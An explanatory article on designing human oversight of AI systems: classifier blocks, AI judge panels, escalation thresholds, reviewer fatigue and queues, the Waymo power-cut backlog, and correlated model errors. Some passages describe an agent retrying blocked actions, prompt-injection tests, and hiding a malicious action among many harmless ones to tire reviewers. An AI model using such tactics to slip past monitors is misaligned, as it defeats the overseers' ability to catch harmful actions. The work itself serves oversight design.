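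Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% could produce more mistaken blocks than correct ones. Anthropic doesn't say how common overeager actions are. If they made up one in 1,000, 10,000 actions would lead to about 8 correct blocks and 40 mistaken ones. This helps explain why a block first goes back to the agent, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. A mistaken block then leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt anyone. If the blocks reach the limit of three in a row or twenty in a session and nobody is there to ask, the program stops.

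This arrangement saves the user time, but a determined agent can make several attempts before anyone hears of it. If the classifier missed 17% of attempts at random, at least one of three would get through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a repeated attempt would often fail for the same reason as the original. Still, a user may want to know about a single blocked destructive command, even if the agent then finds a harmless alternative.

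Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try to hijack its agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. With the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models. Nearly all of the resistance therefore came from the models themselves, and the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier adds.

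The classifier checks only whether an action is permitted. An agent that introduces a calculation error while editing the project's own files has done what the user asked, and the edit never reaches the classifier. To catch that kind of error, the second signal has to assess the work itself.

### Panels of AI judges

A language model can also act as a judge, for example by choosing the better of two answers from other models. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) proposes a way to decide when to accept such a verdict. In a method called "simulated annotators", the judge model predicts several times which answer a person would prefer, each time after seeing a different set of example choices by human annotators. The more these predictions agree, the higher the confidence in the verdict. If confidence is too low, the case goes to a stronger and more expensive model. If it is still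 too low with the strongest model, the system gives no verdict, and a person can decide.

The method sets its confidence thresholds using cases that people have already judged, so that, with high probability, the verdicts it accepts match human preferences at a chosen rate. On a set of chatbot conversations where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while still giving a verdict in nearly 80% of cases.

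The guarantee covers the average over all accepted verdicts, so up to a fifth of them could still be wrong, and it holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. The simulated annotators are all one model answering under different prompts. If that model is biased toward long answers, for example, they may all share the bias and agree, and the case will not be escalated.

A judge from another model family may not make the same mistakes as the original model. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one model's repeated errors also appeared consistently in a larger model from another family. They then tested whether a second model could help detect repeated errors, which semantic entropy misses. They gave the second model the original model's answer and trained a small program to recognise errors using the second model's internal activity. They combined this program's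 score with a similar one taken from the original model.

For repeated errors by a 7-billion-parameter model on science questions, that model's internal activity alone gave an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model from another family raised it to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. A weaker model can therefore help, but the stronger one helped more, which is a problem for anyone who wants to check the best model available. The method also needs labelled examples and access to the second model's internal activity, which most companies that sell models don't provide. Customers who can see only the answers have to compare those instead.

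## When should a case go to a person, and how many cases can people take?

Someone has to decide how much disagreement between the AI system and the second signal is worth a person's time. For a single case and an otherwise idle operator, this means weighing the time a review would take against the harm it might prevent. The decision gets harder when the operator makes mistakes, gets tired, or already has cases waiting.

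### The cost of a review and the cost of an error

Let r be the cost of a review, e the cost of an error, and a the chance that the system is right. Escalating a case costs r. Letting the system act costs e if it is wrong, which averages (1 − a) × e. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

r < (1 − a) × e, or equivalently a < 1 − r/e.

Suppose an error costs four times as much as a review. The threshold for letting the system act is then 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If the system has a 70% chance of being right, letting it act costs an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 reviews, so the case should go to a person. At 90%, acting costs only 0.4 reviews, so the system should act. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold costs less on average, provided the system's chances of being right are estimated correctly. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with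 Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) trace programs that decline to decide when in doubt to work by Chow in 1970.

With disagreement-based escalation, precision is the chance that the primary system is wrong in a disputed case. Reviewing disputes is therefore worthwhile if precision is above r/e, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. At the 30% precision of the invented example at the start, an error has to cost more than about three times as much as a review. At 4% precision, it has to cost more than 25 times as much.

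However, a team that sets its threshold by average precision alone will tend to escalate too many cases. In the same example, the lower threshold had an average precision of 16%, or about six reviews per error. But the 150 cases it added contained only 10 errors, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth more than 15 reviews.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer gets a share h of escalated cases wrong, escalation costs r + h × e, and the threshold drops to 1 − h − r/e. With a 10% error rate and the same four-to-one costs, the threshold is 65% instead of 75%.

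### Do language models follow the rule?

Every time an agent carries on without asking its user, it in effect decides not to send the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models make this decision, using records of real human decisions. The models had to predict, for example, whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, or which of two films a viewer would prefer.

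Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases (for example, lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700). The model made a prediction, then chose to implement it or escalate. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to estimate the level at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
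| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even at a stated accuracy of 100%. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalated far less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

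None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't say how bad an error would be compared with a review. A threshold of 53% makes sense if an error is about twice as bad as a review, and 92% if it is about twelve times as bad. But a company that replaces one model with another may unintentionally change how often its staff hear about doubtful cases.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then left out the stated accuracy and used each model's escalation rate to infer how accurate it expected to be. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), the inferred figure was higher than the model's real accuracy. On average, GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy (80%) was close to its real accuracy (78%), but in individual conditions the inferred figure was anywhere from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. This measure of overconfidence is indirect, since no model stated its confidence,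 and it assumes that models weigh accuracy the same way whether or not they are given a figure.

Overconfidence lowers the effective threshold for escalation. If a model overestimates its accuracy by 15 points and escalates cases when its confidence is below 75%, it will escalate only those where its real chance of being right is below 60%.

Prompting helped, though mainly in combination with reasoning. The researchers checked how often two models made the choice that the 75% rule recommends:

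| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt states that an error costs four reviews | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so differences of a few points mean little.

Further training worked better still. After training on worked examples that took the accuracy from the prompt and calculated the expected cost, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time, even on the film data, which the researchers had kept out of its training. But when they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. On the two datasets they checked, its score fell to about 84% across all cost ratios, and to between 48% and 68% when an error counted as much as four reviews.

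So the model had learned the arithmetic but not how often its own answers were right, and in real work nobody puts that number in the prompt. A record of past disputes can provide a similar number by showing how often the primary system turned out to be right when the second signal disagreed. The thresholds in the table will soon be out of date, since none of the eight models is among today's strongest, but the method would work just as well on newer models.

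### When the person is the weaker judge

A confidence threshold doesn't account for cases that are hard for the model but even harder for the person. Madras and colleagues made this objection in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) and proposed learning to defer, in which a program called a router learns from past decisions where the model and the person each tend to fail. The router then gives each case to whichever is more likely to be right.

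Two invented cases show the difference:

| | Chance the model is right | Chance the person is right | 75% confidence threshold | Learning to defer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case A | 70% | 60% | Person decides | Model decides |
| Case B | 80% | 95% | Model decides | Person decides |

For the same amount of human work, the confidence threshold gives an expected 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.40 correct decisions out of two, and learning to defer gives 0.70 + 0.95 = 1.65.

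According to Alves and colleagues, Mozannar and Sontag showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) that the training objective Madras and colleagues used does not reliably lead to the best router, and proposed one that does. Mozannar and Sontag also trained the model and the router together, without penalising the model for mistakes on cases that go to the person, which lets the model specialise in the cases it keeps. Alves and colleagues warn that if the person is ill or busy, the model has to decide the cases it learned least about.

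Most of the evidence for learning to defer comes from simulated people. Mozannar and Sontag, for instance, tested their method with a simulated expert who was always right about some of ten image categories and guessed at the others. Real people's weaknesses are less clear-cut, and a router needs many of their past decisions, with known outcomes, to learn them. A company can collect such records for fraud alerts, but the user of a coding agent has hardly any.

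In its basic form, learning to defer also puts no limit on how many cases a person gets. If one fraud analyst is better than the model and every colleague, the router should send that analyst every case. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, address this with a method called DeCCaF. One model estimates the chance of fraud, another estimates each analyst's chance of judging the case correctly, and an optimiser finds the assignment with the lowest expected cost that doesn't exceed any analyst's case limit.

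When reviewers have limited time, the best case to review may be one that the model will probably get right. Suppose an analyst can check only one of two payments. The analyst is 5 percentage points more likely than the model to be right about a $5,000 payment, and 40 points more likely to be right about a $100 payment. If a mistake costs the full amount of the payment, reviewing the $5,000 payment saves $250 on average, while reviewing the $100 payment saves $40.

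In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The team can change the workload limits from day to day without retraining anything.

### How a small increase creates a long queue

Even a team with enough hours in the day can fall behind, because cases don't arrive evenly. Suppose a system handles 600 cases an hour, and one operator needs an average of two minutes to review an escalated case. The operator can review at most 30 an hour. If cases arrive at random and the review times vary as the simplest textbook model of a queue assumes, the average wait before a review begins is

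wait = review time × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up.

| Share of cases escalated | Escalations per hour | Operator busy | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 4% | 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 4.5% | 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 4.75% | 28.5 | 95% | 38 minutes |
| 5% | 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Raising the escalation rate from 4% to 4.75% adds fewer than five cases an hour but makes the average wait almost five times as long. At the higher rate, the average case waits more than half an hour even though the operator is free for 5% of the shift, which a manager might mistake for spare capacity.

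Larger teams cope much better with random variation. If ten operators share one queue with ten times as many cases, and each is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is about 1.3 minutes, compared with 18 for a single operator, because one of them is usually about to finish. A developer who supervises several agents alone doesn't have this advantage.

The time counted for a review therefore has to include the wait, which depends on how many other cases the system escalates. A doubtful case might take two minutes when the queue is empty but twenty when the operator is busy 90% of the time, and then it also delays every case behind it. A fixed escalation threshold can't adjust for these delays, so on average it would be better to require more disagreement before escalating when the queue is long, except for actions that would do serious harm.

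### Reviewers who tire

Long sessions may also make people's decisions worse. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models the consequences this would have for a coding agent whose riskier actions go to a human reviewer. Turan labelled 125 actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden, and deliberately included many hard ones. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the simulated agent escalated every action that scored above a threshold.

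The reviewer in the simulation is a formula. The chance of catching a dangerous action at the nth review is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onward.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
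| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, safety follows an inverted U, peaking at a middle rate of escalation. Beyond that rate, the harm from tiring the reviewer outweighs the benefit of further escalations. The curve doesn't come from trials with people, and Turan acknowledges that it follows directly from the assumption that reviewers get worse as they go. Measuring how quickly they do is left to a future human study. The model's assumption that reviewers start out perfect is also generous, given that Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

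The inverted U also depends on the order of the reviews. In Turan's model, even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, whereas an action that nobody reviews always goes through. Extra escalations do harm only because routine cases use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, escalating more could never let more dangerous actions through. A team can sort a backlog by risk, but an agent that needs an answer before its next step can't wait while the day's cases are collected and sorted.

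An attacker could exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a cautious agent that escalates 88% of routine actions lets the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. An agent that escalates 26% is safe until about 100 harmless actions, when its reviewer tires too. These numbers again come from the formula with C = 25. Escalating 88% of 50 actions produces 44 reviews, which is 19 more than the reviewer can do while fresh, and 19 × 0.02 = 38%.

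*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a router that accounts for fatigue when choosing whether a case goes to a person or stays with the model. It bases each choice on the case itself and the number of cases the person has already handled. It learns by trial and error in simulated sessions, with upper and lower limits on the share of cases that go to the person. Late in a session, FALCON may leave a hard case with the model that it would have sent to a fresh expert.

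FALCON's simulated expert becomes more accurate while warming up, then less accurate along an S-shaped curve as fatigue sets in. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls toward 70%. In a session of up to 200 cases, that curve would give an accuracy of about 98% after 50 cases, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. On several sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods when humans did the same share of the work. It also worked with simulated experts whose fatigue curves were not in its training data.

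This is good evidence that a router should account for fatigue if fatigue follows roughly such a curve, which it may not in a given job. Zhang and colleagues assume that people don't recover until the next session, although Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour. Companies that employ people to help driverless cars rely on breaks. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office, May Mobility reports giving its remote assistants ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. Such breaks might restore more accuracy than a better router would, but neither simulation could show this.

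### Errors that come in clusters

The cost rule treats every case separately, but one mistake by an agent can lead to another. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a script in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found the script. The agent later reported that a set-up step was missing, although the step was in code it had already inspected.

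Yan and colleagues represent such sequences with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

current error rate = base rate + the fading effects of past errors.

Suppose an agent normally makes an error in 1% of its steps, but each error raises that rate by 4 percentage points, and the increase halves every ten steps. The error rate is then 5% just after an error, 3% ten steps later and 2% after twenty steps. Under the cost rule, checking every step is normally worthwhile only if an error costs more than 100 times as much as a review. Just after an error, that threshold falls to 20 times the cost of a review.

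Two collections of agent records gave some support for the idea that one error makes another more likely. In 78 coding sessions with 52 errors, a model that included past errors predicted the timing of later ones better than a model without them. The same was true of failures in 9,017 decisions from a benchmark, though the gain there was modest, equivalent to about 15% more likelihood for each failure. Yan and colleagues call the analyses exploratory, and their labels for the coding errors are provisional. Errors may also cluster because part of a task is hard, without one causing another. The cause hardly matters for deciding when to escalate, since a recent error is a warning either way.

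It matters more for their second step, a program that learns when a person should take over from an agent and when to give control back. In the simulation that trained it, closer checking weakens the effect of past errors on later ones, which would not happen if the errors were really caused by a hard task. Each handover carries a penalty, so the program avoids switching back and forth. When the agent started in control, the program put the person in control for 46% of the time. This share fell to 0.9% when errors had half as much effect on later ones, and rose to 74% when they had one and a half times as much.

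After an incident, the program typically keeps a person involved until things have been quiet for a while, then returns control. That seems sensible for real agents too, but the simulation assumes that the supervisor notices every error immediately, and people often don't. Yan and colleagues also exclude emergencies, which need an immediate override.

### The San Francisco power cut

Clusters of cases are harder on a team of reviewers when many machines hit the same problem at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that they can proceed. According to reports at the time, these requests piled up and left cars standing in the road.

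Waymo's own accounts confirm this. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) describes a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog and delayed some answers, adding to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. The cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) dates the surge to about 5 pm, some five hours after the first signals failed. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

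According to the filing, 829 cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo logged as needing outside help. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's report of a later hearing (SFCTA) mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars.

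Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long the cars waited for answers, so nobody outside the company can reconstruct the queue. But its staffing figures show how few requests per car would have overloaded the team. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, as of February 2026. Suppose all 829 cars were on the road together, each request took 30 seconds, and all 70 assistants could help. One request per car every ten minutes would keep 41 assistants busy. One every five minutes would need 83, so the wait would grow by about 11 minutes for every hour the surge lasted. A large team can smooth out random variation in requests, but not handle a load that stays above its capacity.

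City records suggest that the problems started before 5 pm and continued after the suspension. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was blocking traffic when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, and that an ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm arrived 40 minutes late because of another Waymo car. Waymo said in its filing that its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours. That could still be true if the car at the substation had stopped for a different reason. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday, and received most reports between 6 and 8 pm.

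Emergency dispatchers who needed to report that a car was in the way also had to wait for Waymo's staff. They called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The company told Senator Markey in a letter that a car may send a request even when it can confidently proceed, and that it usually resolves the question before anyone answers. On a normal day, a request takes a few seconds of somebody's time, so sending one at the slightest doubt is reasonable. During the power cut, this threshold was far too cautious for a fleet of hundreds, and cars waiting for answers at dark signals blocked streets.

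The same could happen when disagreements trigger escalation. If cars compared their camera images with a map of working traffic lights, the two would conflict at every junction where the lights were out, and every car in the area would call for help.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a whole district as having no power, so that cars there ask less often. This works because the requests had a common cause, so one decision can replace hundreds of separate confirmations. However, a mistaken mark would affect every car in the district. At the hearing, Waymo also described a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

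Waymo representatives at the hearing would not say when the company would have more capacity or how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who wants regulators to set rules for how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. SFMTA has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet and to make companies test those plans with city agencies, on the road if necessary.

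## What if both signals make the same mistake?

When both signals make the same mistake, they agree, so no alert goes to the operator. How often this happens depends on how accurate each signal is and how much their mistakes overlap.

### How accuracy and overlap combine

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two signals that answer the same yes-or-no question:

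shared error = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two signals' error rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if knowing that one signal is wrong gives no clue about the other, and positive if they tend to fail on the same cases. The product p₁·p₂ is how often both would be wrong by chance alone, and the rest of the formula is the extra overlap due to correlation. Each square root is a standard deviation, which measures how much a signal varies between right and wrong across cases.

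The share of the better signal's errors that disagreement exposes is

share exposed = 1 − shared error / (the smaller of p₁ and p₂).

If the primary system is the better signal, as it often is, this share is the recall. For error rates of 10% and 5%, the formulas give these results:

| Correlation (ρ) | Cases in which both are wrong | Share of the better signal's errors exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
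| 0 (independent errors) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (full overlap) | 5.0% | 0% |

Both signals can be wrong together in at most 5% of cases, because the better signal is wrong no more often than that. Two pairs of signals with the same accuracy can therefore differ tenfold in how many errors go undetected.

The correlation between two signals' errors (ρ) is hard to interpret without their error rates. In this example, at ρ = 0.3, about half of the better signal's errors stay hidden because the other signal makes the same mistake. If the better signal's error rate falls from 5% to 1% while ρ and the other signal's error rate stay the same, more than 99% of its remaining errors stay hidden.

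When a question has more than two possible answers, the formula gives the share of cases in which both signals are wrong, but the share in which they make the same mistake may be smaller.

### Too much overlap, or too little accuracy

In the ImageNet test by Fridman and colleagues, the two networks' errors overlapped heavily. Both networks were wrong on about 20% of the pictures, compared with the 7.3% expected if their errors had been independent. This gives a correlation of about 0.66 between their errors.

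When both networks were wrong, they often chose different labels, so identical errors went undetected on only 10.7% of the pictures. If the networks had erred independently, that figure would have been lower, even if they had chosen the same wrong label every time both were wrong.

Anthropic's tester study has a different weakness. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught just 6 of those, or 5%. The other 110 passed both. About 100 would have done so if the testers' and the check's errors had been independent, so the correlation between their errors was only about 0.09.

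Most of that failure comes from the testers' low accuracy. A reviewer who misses 86% of dangerous commands would catch only about 14% of those the check misses, even if their errors were unrelated. More attentive reviewers could therefore help far more here than reviewers whose mistakes differ more from the software's. Reducing the overlap would have helped much more with the image networks.

### Programs written separately

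Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and software compares the results. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Estimates of the method's reliability assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

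Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project, and every version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

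Six of the versions never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Some programmers made the same geometry mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake made one version fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which the first version also failed. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since the common faults that the researchers initially analysed all involved programs from both.

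This result shows that the failures were far from independent, contrary to the assumption, but comparing two versions would still have exposed nearly all of them. The published counts imply that when one version failed, another chosen at random would also have failed less than 2% of the time. One poor version accounted for half of all the failures and lowers that average, but without it the figure would still be below 4%.

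The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were short, written by students, and all solved the same problem. Supporters of N-version programming also attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a partial replication by Hatton, who used a different program and also found that the versions did not fail independently. Hatton later showed that using several versions can still make a system usefully more reliable even when their failures are not independent.

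### AI models that fail alike

Language models' errors seem to overlap much more than those of the students' programs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On the larger one, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. By the same measure, the two ImageNet networks matched about 53% of the time, with 999 wrong labels to choose from.

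Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because many models, like many students, will choose a wrong option that looks plausible. Whatever the cause, the case stays hidden from the operator.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for who made them, which is more worrying for anyone supervising a good model. On the smaller leaderboard, having the same developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points. Increasing one model's accuracy by a standard deviation, with the other model at average accuracy, raised it by about 5 points. Buyers can't always predict which models will make the same mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

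Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and corrected for the agreement that accurate models reach by being right.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. A company that uses a similar AI judge to evaluate its primary system may therefore overestimate that system, because the judge will mark some shared errors as correct.

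Most of the evidence in both studies comes from multiple-choice tests and older models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems without answer options. All 67 models got the same 17 of 330 problems wrong (5.2%). An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was only about 2%, so figures for pairs can understate how often a whole group fails together. Some of the 17 failures could be due to mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading, though probably not all.

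Chen's result sets a limit on voting, which has to choose one of the models' answers. It limits escalation less, because if the 67 models gave several different wrong answers, their disagreement would still send the problem to a person. Escalation depends more on how often the models give the same wrong answer, which Chen's figure does not show.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives a more direct picture of a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

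effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. By a similar estimate, ten human annotators were worth four to six votes, depending on the set of questions.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on only about 0.02%. If a company had sent every item without a unanimous verdict to a person, that person would still have received about 90% of the panel's errors. But they would have had to review 681 of every 1,000 items, which is far more than occasional escalation. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so a panel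 with clearer questions would probably split less often.

When a model is checked against itself, the mistakes can overlap even more. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered hard science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers were the same, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller version of the model was about as accurate overall but less consistent, and when at least 80% of its answers matched, the majority answer was wrong only 36% of the time.

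### Why a different model family helps so little

Models from one developer share data and methods, so an obvious remedy is to take the second signal from another developer's model. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true. They read each model's verdict both from its answer and from a probe, a small program that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true.

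One study measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared error rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The gain is so small because using a different family changes ρ in the formula but not the p₁·p₂ part, which made up about half of the shared error. The researchers repeated the comparison using only the three families with more than one model, because the other two happened to contain weaker models and could appear only in mixed pairs. In this comparison, with the first kind of probe, mixing families reduced the part due to correlation from 4.9% of false claims to 3.8%, while the p₁·p₂ part stayed at about 5%. This improvement of roughly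 one percentage point disappeared when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

Individual pairs differed far more than that, with shared error ranging from 0.5% to 29%. Kohli's results also give a reason not to choose by brand, since the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is better to test candidate pairs on cases like the ones they will handle, and to count both each judge's errors and the errors they share.

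Improving accuracy reduced shared error more dependably. Probes, which read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer, lowered shared error from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. The probes made fewer errors than the written answers, but their errors were no less correlated. Disagreement between two probes still exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors on average.

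This result is much worse than the one from the comparison of student programs, and the kind of question may explain part of the difference. A yes-or-no claim has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap when they looked for errors that one model repeated and a larger model from another family also made consistently. But Gorbett and colleagues used claims from fixed datasets, and they warn that errors may correlate more when one model checks another's work.

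None of these comparisons covers a second signal that uses different information, such as readings from an independent sensor. Such a signal is less likely to make the same mistake as the first, because input that misleads one may not reach the other.

### Checking the cases nobody disputed

The most direct way to find shared errors is to have people check a random sample of the cases on which the signals agree. If 1% of those cases are wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance reaches 95% at 299 cases. The required sample grows quickly as errors become rarer:

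| Error rate among agreed cases | Cases to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one error |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A team that checks 299 cases and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Estimating an error rate requires checking more cases than detecting an error does, about 1,500 to measure a 1% rate to within half a percentage point.

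These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises every error. If auditors were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, they would need to review about 2,200 cases instead of 299. An auditor therefore needs enough time for each case, and should preferably reach a judgement before learning what the two signals concluded.

Audits are an inefficient way to correct errors. In the invented example from the start, 20 of the 900 agreed cases were wrong. Checking 100 agreed cases at random would double the operator's workload and find about two errors, with a 9% chance of finding none, whereas the operator found 30 errors by reviewing the 100 disputed cases. But the audit gives the team an estimate of the recall. A single shared error may also reveal a type of mistake, like the forgotten 180-degree angle, that the team can look for elsewhere.

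Random audits are impractical for rare and catastrophic failures. It would take about three million checks without an error to show with 95% confidence that the signals are wrong in fewer than one in a million of the cases where they agree. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at that level of reliability. In such settings, protection has to come from limits on what the system can do, because a second signal can't provide it.

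### Contradictions and other signs of shared error

Checking for contradictions takes less work and doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Suppose two models each judge the statements "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error.

Gorbett and colleagues give an example with 100 such pairs of statements. Both models accept the false statement in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they both also accept the true one, so the check proves at least 6 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one model is consistently wrong, for instance by accepting "larger" and rejecting "smaller", so the check can't prove a shared error.

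The check initially exposed 71% to 98% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset, but much of this came from models that said yes to nearly everything. After the researchers corrected for this habit, the range was 30% to 78% for written answers and 5% to 77% for probes. The check tends to find the least in the models that a company would most like to use, because these models rarely contradict themselves but can still be wrong.

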